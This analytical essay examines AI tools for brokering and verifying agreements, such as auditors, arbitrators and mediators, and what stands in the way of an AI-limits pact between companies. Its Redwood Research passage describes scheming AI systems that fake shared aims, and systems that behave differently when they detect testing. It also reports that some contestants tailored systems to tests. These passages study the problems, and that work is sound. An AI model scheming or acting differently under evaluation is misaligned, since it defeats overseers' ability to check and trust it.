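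Forethought proposes an AI auditor. The two parties would agree on its questions, and one would give it access to confidential data. The auditor would write a report for both, including how confident it was that it had seen everything, and its operators would then delete the data. Forethought thinks the auditor would have to be very reliable to be really useful. An inspected company might show it fake records, so one of Forethought's suggested first projects is to test whether a program can tell a real environment from a fake one. Another is to find a way to prove which code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. Agents that cooperate after reading each other's code would also need proof that the code they read is the code that is running.

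Forethought also describes AI arbitrators for disputes about whether someone has broken the terms. Language models can already do simple parts of this work, such as extracting the main terms of a contract and explaining a judgment. They can't yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and most disputes over inspections would depend on such evidence.

### Missing examples and missing feedback

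Having no similar cases to learn from is a different problem from having no way to check whether an answer is good, and an AI system can have one problem without the other. The objection about missing examples conflates them.

| | Quick and reliable check | Slow check or none |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | A familiar board game | A peace agreement |
| No similar case | A proof of an open problem | A first treaty |

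In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents had no earlier solution to copy, but a computer could check every step of a proof, so they could easily discard wrong attempts. AI can evidently solve a hard problem without an example when the answer is easy to check.

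Negotiators can test parts of a treaty before signing it, for instance by calculating whether a country would gain by cheating under assumed payoffs, or by staging a mock inspection. But they cannot determine in advance whether governments will still honour the treaty ten years later.

Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers for their nuclear benchmark, so they measured how consistent the models' answers were. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 65% of arms-control prompts and 43% of prompts about escalating a crisis. In the arms-control scenarios, ERNIE recommended cooperating 59% of the time and GLM 28%. A diplomat who asked one model once could easily mistake an answer that depended on chance, or on the choice of model, for expert judgment.

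Consistency would not show that advice was good, either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model (1.9%).

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out what people would need before handing over work that they can't check. It defines full deference as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making strategic decisions. The systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while pursuing others. They must also try hard on tasks where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a poor one, and have sound judgment where feedback is scarce. Redwood Research suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target.

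These qualities are hard to test for because developers can grade only work they can check. They would first have to rule out reasons the tests might mislead, such as a system behaving differently because it can tell it is being tested. Then they would have to show that good performance carries over to work they can't check. After that, they could improve the systems, taking care not to tailor them to the tests as some Concordia contestants seem to have done.

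Redwood Research doesn't think the first systems have to be perfect, provided they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. It is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be. It warns that deferring to them in a rush would carry huge risks.

Governments could use AI to help with a treaty without fully deferring to it. They could let it draft clauses and look for loopholes while making the decisions themselves, although they would catch only the mistakes they could recognise. They can also get feedback from smaller trials. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary one without letting the AI decide the case, and testing its tool for analysing charters on communities that change their rules often. *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), a report from Oxford, similarly calls for pilot projects between technologists and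 people who work in conflict resolution.

### What holds back a pact on AI

The current discussion about limits on AI shows which steps are hardest for companies. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have made their proposals in public, and nothing suggests that AI brokered the exchange. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that would change over time, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Kaplan objected in December to basing the limits on perplexity because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

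Within a few weeks, the companies had found an option to discuss and shared some private figures, but they have not agreed on inspections, penalties or the level of the first limit. AI tools are most developed for finding options, which the companies managed to do without them. Tools for commitment and verification are mostly still proposals.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that agreeing to pause AI is as hard as people say. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all said that AI poses a huge risk, and Grace asks what would stop them if they decided together to pause. They are rich, powerful and used to getting difficult things done, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy. Grace recognises that China's leader would also have to agree, but asks why they could not talk to him or offer him something he wants. If Grace is right,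 the main problem is the lack of a serious attempt, and better negotiating software would make little difference.

Others think trust and enforcement are missing. Forethought says that difficulties with monitoring make many agreements unattainable, especially between countries. On this view, each leader could want a pause and still refuse to sign, because nobody could assure them that the others had stopped. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) argues that a diplomatic breakthrough will still need a person who can sense how others in the room are reacting, even with AI's help.

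Grace suggests that the leaders could work out verification if they tried, and the Montreal negotiators did leave part of their compliance system for later. But countries could estimate one another's CFC production from trade and industrial statistics, whereas a company can train a model in private. A serious attempt would show fairly soon whether verification is a real obstacle or an excuse. Until the companies try, the evidence that verification is hard seems to me stronger than Grace allows, but not strong enough to justify waiting for better tools.

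### When the parties should not agree

Forethought warns that AI companies might use the same tools to collude against the rest of society, and that confidential negotiation could help criminals fix prices or a small group plan a coup. An agreement among competitors to hold back their best products looks much like a cartel to outsiders, even when the real reason is safety. A mediator that is good at finding terms all the companies will accept won't necessarily account for customers or smaller rivals who are not part of the negotiation.

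Openness would help outsiders tell an honest safety agreement from an agreement to fix prices. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation, or in tools for analysing charters if everyone has them. Confidential negotiation and monitoring are harder to make safe, because the secrecy that lets rivals share information also hides what they do with it. A regulator could ask to see the final terms and the questions put to the auditor without seeing the companies' technical secrets. Companies with an honest safety agreement should accept this more readily than companies that are fixing prices.
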